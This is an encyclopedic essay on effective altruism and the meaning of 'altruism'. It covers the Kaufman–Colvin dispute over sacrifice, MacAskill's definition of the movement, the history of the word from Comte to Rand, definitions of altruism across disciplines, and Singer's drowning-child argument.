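# Effective altruism's case for judging charity by results, and whether it should be called altruism

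## What the dispute is about

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and of acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement that has pursued this project since about 2011. Its members compare charities and choose careers partly for their effects on other people, and many give away a fixed share of their income. According to the movement's home page, *Find the best ways to help others*, more than 11,000 people have pledged a tenth of their income. Critics have raised many objections to the project, two of which concern giving itself. Some hold that a gift has a moral worth that its results do not measure. Some add that aiming for large effects while sacrificing little should not be called "altruism".

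Both objections came up in a short exchange in September 2013. Jeff Kaufman, an American programmer and early supporter of the movement, had read an attack on it that puzzled him. Kaufman (2013) replied in *Altruism isn't about sacrifice* that he took altruism to mean helping people. He granted that helping usually involves some sacrifice, but said he would count having a larger effect with less sacrifice as an improvement, and that he chose his own activities on that basis.

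The critic Kaufman quoted without naming was Zoe Colvin, a novelist and former editor of parliamentary transcripts, whose article had appeared the day before in the Australian magazine *Overland*. Colvin (2013), in *Affective altruism*, described hearing Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about global poverty helped inspire the movement, at the Melbourne Writers Festival. She had hoped for advice on self-sacrifice in daily life, especially on giving time to people who bore you. Singer talked instead about cost-effective charities, an Oxford philosopher who lived on £18,000 a year and donated the rest of his salary, and a former student who had gone into banking and gave away $100,000 a year. Colvin thought that followers of the movement were buying absolution by direct debit without changing their comfortable lives. "True altruism involves self-sacrifice," she concluded; "Singer's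 altruism involves salary sacrifice and nothing more."

The last phrase is a pun that readers outside Australia may miss. The Australian Taxation Office's *Salary sacrificing* describes salary sacrifice as an arrangement in which an employee gives up part of their pay in return for benefits of similar value, such as a car or pension contributions. Because nobody ends up much worse off, the joke fits Colvin's wider charge that effective altruists get their money's worth in meaning and a clear conscience.

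In the discussion below the article, Colvin wrote that she "couldn't be more in favour" of giving to charity as Singer suggested, and that she had only expected to hear something new. Her own example of true self-sacrifice was long and regular conversation with a lonely bore. One reader answered that giving a million dollars would cost Bill Gates nothing and would put the reader in debt for life, but both gifts would be altruistic because both would be unselfish acts for the good of others. Another found her objection oddly self-centred, since it seemed to rank twenty difficult minutes a day with an unpleasant person above saving ten children from malaria.

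Kaufman suggested that he and his critic "taboo" the word. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* describes this technique for untangling arguments, in which the parties ban a word and all its synonyms so that each has to spell out what they meant by it. Kaufman guessed that his critic would replace "altruism" with something like "making substantial sacrifices for the benefit of others", and he would replace it with "working to benefit others". They could then discuss why she thought substantial sacrifice important in itself, though he did not predict that they would agree.

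Kaufman's second proposal is in some tension with his willingness to drop the word "altruism" in private conversation. He wrote that in public discussion, people like him should push for an understanding of altruism that is not about giving things up. Someone who cuts their income to the world average, or who delivers meals on foot in extreme heat, sacrifices a great deal, but Kaufman cares about how much they help.

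Kaufman himself gives heavily. *Donations*, where he publishes yearly accounts, shows that he and his wife, Julia Wise, gave $98,950 in 2013, 41% of an income of $244,000, and about half of their income in most years since. Other heavy givers share his dislike of the vocabulary. A post on the blog of GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities, is headed "Effective altruism is not about sacrifice", and its author is put off when people call effective altruists selfless.

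### The definition and what it leaves open

The movement has no official definition. The closest to one came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who led the drafting, later gave a stricter version. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) divides effective altruism into a field of research and a practice. The research is "the use of evidence and careful reasoning" to discover how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources", and MacAskill tentatively understands the good "in impartial welfarist terms". The practice is the use of those findings "to try to improve the world".

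"Welfarist" means that doing good consists in raising well-being, and "impartial" means that everyone's well-being counts equally. MacAskill's exact condition is that two worlds containing the same finite set of people are equally good if the people in one can be matched one-to-one with people in the other who have the same level of well-being. In an example from MacAskill and Pummer's *Effective Altruism* (2020), an outcome in which Anya has 1 unit of well-being, Basilio 10 and Chloe 100 is exactly as good as one in which Chloe has 1, Anya 10 and Basilio 100. The condition still allows extra weight for whoever is worst off, as long as it does not matter who that is.

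The important word in the quarrel between Kaufman and Colvin is "given". A person can do more good by devoting more resources to it or by using the same resources better, and MacAskill's definition concerns only the second. It sets no amount that anyone should give and doesn't require anyone to give at all. His main defence of this omission is that it lets people with very different moral views take part. Under this definition, a millionaire who carefully gives one per cent of her income to the best programme she can find is practising effective altruism with that one per cent, while a man who gives most of his wages to whichever appeal has the most moving photograph is not.

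MacAskill and Pummer also add the words "without violating constraints", which excludes stealing for a good charity. They count anyone who is genuinely trying to do the most good as an effective altruist, even if the attempt fails. They treat being an effective altruist as a matter of degree, like being a fast runner.

### Outcome, sacrifice and motive

The dispute involves three views. The outcome view is that people should choose and judge a gift by how much good it does for others, compared with other uses of the same resources. The sacrifice view is that what the giver gives up is part of the gift's moral worth, whatever the gift achieves. The motive view is that a gift's moral worth depends on why the person gave it.

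"Sacrifice" here means a loss of well-being that someone knowingly accepts for another's sake. The amount of money given can be a poor guide to the size of that loss. Suppose a care worker, an investor and a restaurant owner each make one donation this year. The good that results can be counted in healthy years, meaning extra years of life in good health for one person.

| | Care worker | Investor | Restaurant owner |
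|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $30,000 | $3,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Gift | $3,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Programme's cost per healthy year | $1,000 | $100 | $200 |
| Healthy years gained | 3 | 300 | 50 |
| Loss to the giver | Goes without a car | Will not notice | Expects to earn it back in new custom |
| Reason for giving | To help strangers | To help strangers | To be in the local paper |

The investor ranks first by results, the restaurant owner second and the care worker a distant last. The care worker ranks first by sacrifice, with the other two about level. The investor will not feel his loss. The restaurant owner expects to profit, and even if the publicity failed, his loss would not be a sacrifice in the sense just given, because he did not accept it for anyone else's sake. The care worker and the investor rank equally by motive, and the restaurant owner ranks last.

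Few people hold these views in their pure form. The sacrifice view treats what the giver gives up as only part of a gift's worth, so someone who holds it could still prefer the investor's gift overall, if 300 healthy years outweigh a year without a car. Neither Colvin nor Kaufman tried to answer the hard question of how to weigh the two.

If the care worker hears about the investor's programme and sends her $3,000 there instead, she buys 30 healthy years rather than 3. She still goes without the car and still wants to help strangers, so her gift is worth the same as before on the sacrifice and motive views, but ten times as much on the outcome view. Her total is still below the restaurant owner's 50, but ranking people by totals alone would mostly rank them by wealth. The outcome view compares a gift with other uses of the same money. Each $1,000 she gives now buys ten healthy years, while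 each $1,000 from the restaurant owner buys five, so she ranks equal to the investor and above the restaurant owner.

The same comparison favors the investor, because it counts the $30,000 he gave and leaves out the $2,970,000 he kept. Much of the force of Colvin's complaint about "sparing the poor a few crumbs from our table" comes from this omission. The definition of effective altruism doesn't address the complaint because it doesn't cover how much to give, though individual effective altruists, including Singer, do have views on that.

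### Charities, acts, givers and the name

Kaufman and Colvin could each accept much of what the other believes, because they were partly answering different questions. One question is which charity to choose. The care worker's motive and sacrifice do not help her decide this, since both are the same wherever the $3,000 goes. Colvin disagreed little with Singer on this question. Her main criticism, that he passed over the causes of poverty, is about effects, since money spent on those causes might do more good than money spent on preventing blindness. If she is right, the outcome view itself would favour spending the money on those causes.

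Judging an act and judging the person who did it are separate matters. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the difference in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that someone who saves a drowning man does right, whether from duty or in the hope of payment. In his view, a motive cannot make an action right or wrong, but it matters a great deal in judging the person. Similarly, he considered a sacrifice wasted if it neither increases total happiness nor tends to, but he thought that while the world is so badly arranged, the readiness to sacrifice one's own happiness for that of others is the highest virtue a person can have.

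Mill's distinction between the worth of an act and the worth of the person who does it lets a utilitarian say that the investor made the best gift and that the care worker may well be the best person. This removes much of the apparent conflict. Some remains, because people who judge charity by sacrifice or motive may hold that these also change the worth of the act, which Mill flatly denied.

Virtue ethicists, who start from what a good person is like, can condemn a large gift made for prestige, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) notes. But they also find something missing in a donor who means well and does not think, so they too would count it against the care worker if she never asked what her $3,000 would do. They would not judge anyone's character from a single donation, though.

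Whether the gift is altruistic is a separate question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, an act is altruistic in a strong sense if the agent does it believing they will lose some well-being by it, and in a weak sense if they do it at least partly to benefit someone else. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and phones the box office so that someone else can have the seat acts from pure altruism but sacrifices nothing. The care worker's gift is altruistic in both senses, the investor's only in the weak sense, and the restaurant owner's in neither.

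A gift can be altruistic even if it adds no healthy years to anyone's life, and according to the entry, an altruistic motive does not make an act justified or praiseworthy. So even if Kaufman is right that what matters is how much people help, that does not settle what "altruism" means. Singer (2015), in *What Is Effective Altruism?*, concedes that it "may seem odd" for a movement with altruism in its name to have a definition that mentions neither motives nor sacrifice. He still calls effective altruists altruists because their overriding concern is to do the most good they can. By that test of motive, the restaurant owner would not be an altruist, even with his 50 healthy years.

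Each of these questions requires different evidence. Trials and cost records can show what a charity changes and how much that costs, which is most of what a donor needs to choose between two programmes with the same aim, but they cannot determine how many cases of blindness are as bad as one death. The worth of an act has to be settled by philosophical argument. Experiments can show which gifts people praise and how much a visible sacrifice sways them, but people may praise the wrong things. Studies and biographies of people who have donated half their income, or a kidney to a stranger, offer evidence about whether such givers feel a loss and what moved them. The meaning of "altruism" depends on past and present usage. However, usage cannot settle whether the movement chose its name well, since MacAskill describes defining effective altruism as a kind of engineering, the making of a concept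 that would improve the world if people adopted it.

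## The word "altruism" from Comte to the naming of effective altruism

Auguste Comte (1798–1857), the French philosopher who also named sociology, introduced the word *altruisme* in 1851. The historian Thomas Dixon, in a short history of the word, traces it to the Latin *alter* ("other"). Suzanne Keen (2012), in *'Altruism' Makes a Space for Empathy, 1852*, traces it to the Italian *altrui* ("other people's"). Comte wanted a new word for a particular dispute, even though the words "charity" and "benevolence" already existed.

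As a young man, Comte had worked as secretary to the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon, whose followers feared that self-interest alone could not hold the new industrial society together. The Saint-Simonians cited repeated commercial crises as evidence against economists' claim that competition turned selfish behaviour into public benefit. In *Comte, Altruism and the Critique of Political Economy*, Steiner (2015) places the word "altruism" in this dispute, arguing that Comte meant it to counter the idea that human action has a selfish foundation.

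Comte supported his case with a theory of the brain adapted from phrenology, a since-discredited science that assigned mental faculties to particular regions of the brain. His table of brain functions included ten instincts. Five, including hunger and the sex drive, served the individual. The desires for power and for approval were also selfish, but people could satisfy them only through others. The remaining three, attachment, veneration and kindness, were altruistic, and he placed them at the front of the brain. He ranked kindness as the weakest of the ten. For Comte, the "great human problem" was how to make the altruistic instincts prevail over the stronger selfish ones.

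So "altruism" at first meant a kind of motive. Comte classified motives without regard to how much people gave up when acting on them, and he even counted the maternal instinct as selfish, although mothers give up a good deal for their children.

### Living for others

Comte's *Catechism of Positive Religion* (1852) is a set of conversations between a woman and a priest of his new Religion of Humanity. In it, he attacked Christian morality for teaching that benevolent feelings are "foreign to our nature". His religion had saints, festivals and hymns but no God, and its motto was "live for others". Dixon's *La science du cerveau et la religion de l'Humanité* quotes Comte's claim that this motto naturally summed up all of positive morality, meaning a morality founded on science.

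The motto was very demanding. According to the libertarian writer George H. Smith, Comte rejected the Golden Rule because treating others as you would like them to treat you involves "a purely personal calculation". He thought loving your neighbour as yourself was better, but still had a "stain of selfishness". He allowed people to look after themselves only as much as they needed to stay alive and useful. He also denied that anyone has rights, because he thought everyone is born owing humanity more than a lifetime of service could repay.

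Comte's motto required people to stop putting themselves first, but following it was not necessarily a sacrifice, because a sacrifice requires a loss of well-being. Comte thought that living for others was "the only means of freely developing the whole existence of man". He expected it to be the best life available, though he insisted that nobody should choose it for that reason. Colvin could therefore claim Comte's authority for the view that altruists must give up their own interests as a goal, but not for the view that they must end up worse off.

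Comte also sometimes extended altruism beyond feelings. According to Steiner, he saw the division of labour as its "objective" side, because a baker or a weaver already works mostly for other people's benefit, even if they think only of earning a living. Comte wanted education to make them aware of this. He also admired gifts, which he called the "oldest and noblest" way of passing on wealth, and thought industrial society should bring them back.

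John Stuart Mill, who respected Comte's early work on science, considered the later Comte "a morally-intoxicated man". In an 1865 essay that Steiner quotes, Mill compared him to the extreme Calvinists, who require every believer to be a saint and damn those who are not. Mill objected to the compulsion, but he shared the aim and wanted education to cultivate altruism "far beyond the point of absolute moral duty".

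### The Victorians and Ayn Rand

The critic George Henry Lewes introduced the word into English in an October 1852 article for the *Westminster Review*. For decades afterwards, writers tended to put it in quotation marks. The historian H. S. Jones, reviewing Dixon's 2008 book *The Invention of Altruism* for Reviews in History, writes that educated Victorians disliked the word's mixture of Latin and Greek, and Christians disliked its origins. In 1871 the clergyman Frederic Farrar asked whether altruism was really a sweeter or better word than charity. By 1895, as Dean of Canterbury, he was urging people to rouse themselves to "genuine Altruism".

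Even then its meaning was unsettled. Henry Labouchere, a Member of Parliament arguing against votes for women in 1897, apologised for the expression when he called woman "essentially an altruist", by which he meant that she worked through somebody else. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought that altruism could only mean acting from another person's motives, which he considered absurd.

Dixon distinguishes three meanings of "altruism" that Victorian writers often conflated. Psychological altruism is selfless motivation. Behavioural altruism is action that benefits others, whatever its intention. Ethical altruism is the doctrine that the moral good is the good of others. Many Victorian moralists wanted to instil the motive so that people would live by the doctrine, so they had little reason to distinguish the two.

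Herbert Spencer, the most famous English philosopher of his day, did more than anyone else in Britain to spread the word, and he also changed its meaning. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he applied it to any action that normally "benefits others instead of benefiting self", including a single-celled organism splitting in two, which he called "physical altruism".

Spencer expected this to seem absurd to readers who "understand by altruism only the conscious sacrifice of self to others". He answered that conscious and unconscious sacrifices are essentially the same, because both use up the body. A cell that divides gives away its substance, a nursing mother gives milk, and anyone who makes an effort for their young uses up some tissue. Spencer had removed motive from the meaning of altruism but still required a sacrifice, though a purely physical one. His remark about these readers also shows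 that by 1879 some people already took altruism to mean deliberate self-sacrifice.

Spencer rejected Comte's motto, which he thought as mistaken as pure selfishness. According to Steiner, he argued that if one altruist accepts another's generosity and then returns it, both finish where they began. Spencer predicted that as societies grew richer, people would have fewer chances to help each other and would compete for them. Eventually, the most considerate people would hold back to let others be generous.

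Meanwhile the churches were adopting the word. The evangelist Henry Drummond wrote in 1894 of "unselfishness, sympathy, and self-sacrifice for Others". That year an obituary in *The Times* praised the "spirit of altruism" of a "meek and self-denying" London vicar. Comte had coined the word for a rival to Christianity, but it now described a model clergyman and had become associated with self-denial.

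The early dictionaries defined altruism less strictly, without mentioning any sacrifice by the altruist. Émile Littré's French dictionary of 1863 defined *altruisme* as a set of benevolent inclinations. James Murray published the first English dictionary entry in 1884, in what became the *Oxford English Dictionary*, and defined altruism as "Devotion to the welfare of others, regard for others, as a principle of action". Murray had hesitated between "professing" and "practising" altruism, and discarded the quotations he had collected from *The Data of Ethics*.

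Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, condemned altruism in its self-denying sense. In a July 1943 letter that Smith quotes, she hoped to make the word "become a shameful term". She defined altruism as "the placing of others above self, of their interests above one's own". Smith considers this consistent with ordinary dictionary definitions, such as "unselfish regard for or devotion to the welfare of others", but Rand's definition is narrower. It excludes someone who gives a stranger's interests the same weight as their own, even though that person has an unselfish regard for the stranger.

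Smith is more convincing when he compares Rand with Comte, whose system closely matches the altruism she attacked. He does not know whether she read Comte directly, but her magazine printed two long extracts from the *Catechism* in 1971, in a feature called the "Horror File". Some of her followers accept that people ordinarily use the word more loosely. *Altruism* (2010), from the Atlas Society, which promotes her philosophy, explains that it uses the word to mean sacrifice to society, while many people mean something like "basic decency or generosity".

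These documents show that both uses of "altruism" are established. Writers since Comte have used the word for concern for others, with no mention of sacrifice, and they have used it for self-sacrifice since the 1870s at the latest. So Kaufman was not inventing a meaning in 2013, and neither was Colvin.

It is harder to say how common each use was. Dixon calls altruism a fashionable watchword of the 1880s and 1890s, but Jones searched the parliamentary debates and found only two uses of the word in the century, both from 1895. Jones also points out that tracing a single word can give a lopsided history of the idea. Victorian Christians had been preaching service to others for years under older names, and they barely appear in a book about people who used the word "altruism".

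We also can't tell from the word's history which use is better. Rand and Colvin both tied altruism to sacrifice, but Rand thought it a curse and Colvin thought it admirable. Comte invented the word, but that doesn't settle the question either, because few people who call a kidney donor altruistic would accept his opinions about rights or about the front of the brain.

### Four disciplines, several definitions

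Researchers have since given altruism several technical meanings. Christine Clavien and Michel Chapuisat, who reviewed them in 2013, complained that the notion had become "so plastic" that it was often hard to tell what an author meant by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* distinguishes the main ones.

In biology, an organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness and raises another's. Fitness is, roughly, the number of descendants an organism will have. The definition involves no motive, so a creature without a mind can qualify. It also excludes much of what Spencer counted as altruism, because parents who exhaust themselves raising their young are usually increasing their own fitness.

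Psychologists such as Daniel Batson, who has spent decades testing whether altruism exists, define it by motive. Batson asks whether people ever have an *ultimate* desire for someone else's well-being, one that does not depend on a further aim. A man who wants his neighbour to recover so that he can borrow her car has only an instrumental desire for her health. His desire would be ultimate if he wanted her to recover and had no further aim.

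Batson's experiments study people's motives by giving them choices with unpleasant consequences. In one from 1981, students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. The students could offer to take her place. If they refused, some were free to leave, while others would have to watch eight more rounds. Some had also seen a questionnaire that made Elaine's values look much like their own, which tends to increase sympathy.

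Anyone who only wants to escape an upsetting sight should leave when leaving is easy. The students who sympathised with Elaine tended to help even then, as they would if they cared about her suffering for her sake. The result is not conclusive, because some of them may have expected the memory to keep troubling them after they left. And when Batson's team described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful" in a later version, sympathetic students also became less willing to help if they had an easy way out. Batson's theory can accommodate this, since someone may really want to help but want even more to avoid pain. Such a person can have an altruistic motive without giving anything up or doing anyone any good.

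Economists and others who study behaviour in games usually call an act altruistic only if it has a cost to the agent. One definition that Clavien and Chapuisat found, "behavioural altruism", covers any act that benefits others at some cost to the agent, provided the agent can foresee no repayment. Another, "preference altruism", also requires a preference for improving other people's welfare, though the agent may have that preference for selfish reasons. Some primatologists and developmental psychologists count any helpful behaviour as altruistic, even if it costs the helper nothing.

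Philosophers mostly define altruism by motive, as Batson does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Kraut counts an act as altruistic if at least one motive for it is to benefit someone else for that other person's sake. A driver who slows down near playing children because she cares about them acts altruistically, even if she is in no hurry and also wants to avoid legal trouble.

| Sense | Cost to the actor | Benefit to others | Motive |
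|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes, in fitness | Yes, in fitness | Irrelevant |
| Psychology (Batson) | Not needed | Desired, but need not follow | An ultimate desire for another's well-being |
| Economics: behavioural altruism | Yes, with no foreseeable repayment | Yes | Irrelevant |
| Economics: preference altruism | Yes | Desired | A preference for others' welfare, possibly selfish underneath |
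| Helping behaviour | Not needed | Yes | Irrelevant |
| Philosophy (Kraut) | Only in the strong sense | Desired, but need not follow | Concern for another's good for their sake |

Whether the care worker, the investor and the restaurant owner count as altruists depends on the definition. All three do if helping others is enough. The restaurant owner is not a behavioural altruist, because he expects to earn his $10,000 back. The investor is one if cost means money, since he is $30,000 poorer, but may not be if it means a loss of well-being, because he will not notice the difference. Donors and charities do not usually ask whether gifts left the donors with fewer descendants, which they would need to know to apply the biological definition.

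Kraut comes close to Colvin's complaint when he imagines a man who never does anything unless it is best for himself. The man can still act partly for the good of others when their interests coincide with his, so all his acts might be altruistic in the weak sense. Yet it would be odd to call him an altruistic person. Effective altruists who look for ways to do more good with less sacrifice are not in his position unless they would refuse to make any sacrifice at all. Still, the example shows that a critic can accept that an act is altruistic and reasonably deny that the person is.

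*Defining Altruism*, a master's dissertation from the University of Edinburgh, gives a rough count of how scholars divide over whether altruism must involve a cost. It compares 30 definitions of human altruism from works published between 1939 and 2021, found by searching a worldwide library catalogue for academic books with some form of the word in the title. Of the 24 definitions that took a position on cost, 12 required the altruist to bear a cost or a risk and 12 did not, though three of the latter ruled out any benefit to the altruist.

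Definitions that required a cost usually also required that someone benefit, while the others mostly required only an intention to help. This is roughly the difference between judging an act from the outside and judging it by what the person had in mind. Four philosophers required a cost and two did not, while among psychologists one did and five did not. These numbers are far too small to support firm conclusions, and the sample includes few economists because they mostly publish papers.

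Of the 30 definitions, 29 described altruists as putting others before themselves. This is more awkward for effective altruism than the split over cost, because MacAskill's definition allows a donor to give one per cent of her income to others and put herself first with the rest.

### The vote of December 2011

People combined the words "effective" and "altruism" several years before the movement existed. In January 2003 a contributor named Anand wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" for the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the future of technology. Anand wrote that giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation was altruistic, and more so than spending it on presents for someone you love. But if the donor knew of a way to do much more good with the money, using it that way would be "more helpful, more altruistic", even if it was less emotionally satisfying. On this view a gift becomes more altruistic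 as its results improve, which is a stronger claim than any Kaufman made to Colvin.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, used the phrase "effective altruist" in a blog post in 2007. He wrote that effective altruists need to think about the "unexciting inky zeroes" in a large number as well as respond to the sight of a struggling, oil-soaked bird. He later declined credit for coining the term on the basis of one sentence.

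The name came into general use separately, through two groups in Oxford that by 2011 were planning to register as a single charity so that they could employ staff. Giving What We Can asked people to pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours advised them on choosing careers that do good. The new charity's working title was the High Impact Alliance. The groups also wanted a word for the sort of person they hoped to attract. They usually said "super-hardcore do-gooder", a joke at their own expense. In October MacAskill wrote to colleagues that "do-gooder" was the current term "and it sucks".

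After some brainstorming, one member sent round lists of words to combine. The words for a kind of person included "altruist", "do-gooder", "utilitarian", "humanist", "philanthropist" and the invented "benetarian". The adjectives included "hardcore", "rational", "optimal", "evidence-based" and "effective". The final shortlist had fifteen names, nine of which contained "altruism" or "altruist". The rest included the Effective Utilitarian Community, the Evidence-based Philanthropy Association and the Big Visions Network.

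MacAskill dates the vote to 3 December 2011 and names the seventeen people who took part. "Centre for Effective Altruism" won by a clear margin. Some had preferred "rational altruism" or "strategic altruism", so the disagreement was largely about the adjective. Nobody felt very strongly about the name. They did not intend the legal entity they were naming to have any public presence, and MacAskill thought "effective altruism" was too abstract an idea to catch on.

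For a while he seemed to be right. Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* (March 2012) lists eight labels in circulation, including "efficient charity", "optimal philanthropy", "smart aid" and "effective altruism". Kaufman was inclined towards "smart giving" or "effective giving", neither of which contains the word he and Colvin later argued about. But 80,000 Hours began to use "effective altruism" on its website, a Facebook group adopted it in November 2012, and by February 2013 Kaufman noted that the community seemed to have settled on it. That spring Singer used it in a popular TED talk, and a few months later Colvin heard Singer speak in Melbourne.

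### Why the definition leaves out sacrifice

The vote gave the movement a name but no definition, so people supplied their own. MacAskill lists five, and only Singer's includes a claim about what people ought to do. Singer holds that to meet even a basic ethical standard, people must put much of what they can spare towards helping others, and that to be fully ethical, they must do the most good they can.

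MacAskill left out any requirement of sacrifice when he drafted the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition, on which Kaufman's wife, Julia Wise, also worked. He had surveyed the movement's leaders in 2015, and 80% of those who replied thought the definition should not include a sacrifice component, while 12.5% thought it should. He also asked whether the definition should make any moral demand, for example that people who are trying to do good ought to do as much of it as they can. Seventy per cent were against and 20% in favour.

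MacAskill was trying to match the leaders' understanding of the term, and these figures are good evidence of what they wanted it to mean. The figures are poor evidence of what the leaders believed about sacrifice, because a person can think the rich have a heavy duty to give and still prefer to keep that duty out of a definition. Singer apparently did, since he endorsed the Centre's version.

Besides wanting to include people with different moral views, MacAskill had a practical reason for leaving sacrifice out of the definition. Giving What We Can had tried presenting its pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and found that "opportunity" persuaded many more people, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. He also thought that moral philosophers had neglected how to do the most good with given resources, compared with how much morality requires, and that the omission would direct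 attention to the first question.

Ordinary members disagreed about whether they were under an obligation. Two surveys asked whether they saw effective altruism more as an "opportunity" or as an "obligation":

| Answer | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation (in 2017, also "moral duty") | 21% | 56.5% |
| Opportunity | 34% | 37.7% |
| Both | 42% | Not offered |

The share answering "obligation" more than doubled in two years, probably because the 2017 survey dropped the most popular answer, "both". The share answering "opportunity" hardly changed, so most people who would have answered "both" seem to have chosen "obligation" when they had to pick one. That is only a guess, because different people may have answered each time. The 2017 survey's 1,843 respondents were not a random sample, since anyone could fill it in and the organisers advertised it as widely as they could within the movement.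 MacAskill treats the results as only suggestive.

Neither survey asked how much people should give up. Someone may feel obliged to give an amount they will never miss, while someone else may see giving away half their income as a wonderful opportunity. The answers also don't show whether the members were altruists in Kraut's sense. Kraut distinguishes altruistic motives from moral ones. A man who returns a borrowed book on time only because he promised to is acting morally, but not altruistically. The same would be true of a member who gave purely out of duty, without caring about the people it helped. But people can feel a duty to help and also care about those they help, and both kinds of member could choose "obligation" in a survey.

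Some members have since argued that "effective altruism" is no longer the right name for the movement, but the movement's home page still uses it as of 2026. Philosophers use it too, though not always under the heading of altruism. Kraut's encyclopedia entry on altruism mentions effective altruism only in passing and refers readers to the entry on philanthropy for more.

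## The argument for judging a gift by its results

Mill's remark about wasted sacrifices comes from his reply to critics such as Thomas Carlyle, who thought that people could do without happiness and that learning to renounce it was the beginning of virtue. Mill agreed that people could do without it, and thought nineteen-twentieths of mankind already did so involuntarily. But he thought that heroes and martyrs give up their happiness for the sake of something else, and he assumed they would not do so if they expected it to help no one. Someone who renounces pleasure for any purpose other than helping others, he wrote, deserves no more admiration than "the ascetic mounted on his pillar", a reference to the early Christian hermits who lived on top of columns.

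Mill's question works well for a firefighter, who would not run into a building she knew to be empty. It works less well for the hermit, who was on the pillar for the sake of God and would have said so, though Mill did not count that as a good enough purpose.

C. S. Lewis, a Christian writer and not a utilitarian, made a similar complaint in a sermon in Oxford in June 1941. In *The Weight of Glory And Other Addresses*, Lewis (1949) guessed that nineteen out of twenty good men of his day would name unselfishness as the highest virtue, where the great Christians of the past would have named love. He disliked the change because "unselfishness" suggests going without good things more than securing them for others, "as if our abstinence and not their happiness was the important point". He added that the New Testament says a lot about self-denial but does not treat it as an end in itself.

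Lewis supports only part of the outcome view. He agrees with Mill that going without is not the point of helping. But the love he values is a motive rather than a result, and his complaint doesn't imply that a loving person must help as many people as possible.

### Singer and the drowning child

The essay that did most to inspire effective altruism is Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", published in 1972. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid and expected to spend £440 million on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints the essay with a later postscript. Its main argument runs as follows:

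1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money to relief funds, and can do so without sacrificing anything comparable.
4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

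Singer supports the second step with an example. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. They ought to wade in, because muddying their clothes is insignificant beside the child's death. He then argues that the principle behind this judgment takes no account of distance, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. He also argues that the obligation is no weaker when millions of other people could help, just as a bystander at the pond is no less obliged to act because others are standing around doing nothing.

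If Singer is right, much of what people call charity is a duty. He denies that giving to famine relief is supererogatory, meaning good but not required.

The second step above is Singer's strong principle. It requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them living much like the refugees. He also offers a moderate principle, which requires people to prevent only *very* bad things, and only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer accepts the strong principle, but he included the moderate one to show that even an assumption he thought undeniable would change how rich people live.

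In his postscript, Singer concedes to the philosopher John Arthur that the moderate principle is too easy to escape, because someone could sincerely believe that dressing fashionably is morally significant. The objection to the strong principle is that it demands too much. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry and Øverland (2011) argue that people do not generally have to make more than a moderate sacrifice, even to save a child who is dying in front of them. If they are right, the strong principle is false, but people would still have to save the child in the original pond case, because getting their clothes muddy is less than a moderate sacrifice.

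Singer treats sacrifice only as a limit on duty. He uses the word to cover losses to the helper, doing something wrong in itself, and failing to promote some other good. The larger the sacrifice, the weaker the case for requiring the rescue, and nothing in the argument makes a rescue better because it requires more sacrifice. If the passer-by has time to take off a good pair of shoes before wading in, they should, because ruining the shoes doesn't help the child. Someone could accept all of this and still admire a rescuer more for losing more, because Singer is arguing about what people must do, not how much credit they deserve.

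The argument also provides less basis for choosing between charities than its influence on effective altruism might suggest. Akova (2020), in *Effective Altruism and Extreme Poverty*, argues that the moderate principle leads only to altruism, and that effective altruism needs a separate premise about effectiveness. Suppose a donor can afford to save the sight of either one person or ten others, but not both. Helping the ten means leaving the one to go blind, which is surely morally significant, so the moderate principle does not require helping the ten. The strong principle does, provided that the sight of ten people matters much more than the sight of one. Singer himself wrote in the postscript that aid should be of whatever type is most effective.

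### The outcome view step by step

A simpler argument supports the outcome view directly, without claiming that anyone has to give:

1. The purpose of charity is to do good for the people it helps.
2. A gift that does more of this good with the same resources serves that purpose better.
3. What a gift costs the giver adds nothing to the good it does for others.
4. So the better of two uses of the same resources is the one that does more good for others, whatever it costs the giver.

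Suppose a retired teacher decides to give the $1,000 she saved for a holiday to an eye clinic. One clinic spends $1,000 on each operation to cure blindness, and another spends $100. (These prices are invented, and how much real charities differ has to be measured.) Her money would cure one person at the first clinic and ten at the second. Her sacrifice and motive are the same either way, so even someone who cares a great deal about sacrifice should prefer the second clinic, as long as results count for something.

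Suppose that before the teacher gives the money, her sister offers to pay for the holiday. The teacher no longer gives anything up, but the ten patients benefit just as much. On the outcome view her gift is as good as it was, while on the sacrifice view it has lost some of its worth. A utilitarian would also be pleased about the holiday, since the teacher's happiness counts too.

The first step fits the teacher's gift. If she learned that the clinic had never opened, she would think the gift had failed, even though she had missed her holiday. But people also give for other purposes, several of which Berkey describes in a review of *The Ethics of Giving*, a 2018 collection of essays. Christine Swanton, a virtue ethicist, holds that someone can properly choose where to give out of love, loyalty or gratitude to a community. Paul Woodruff, the book's editor, compares people who have profited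 from unjust institutions to people holding stolen goods, who should return them to the owners. A man who owes his neighbour $1,000 does not repay the debt by sending the money to someone needier.

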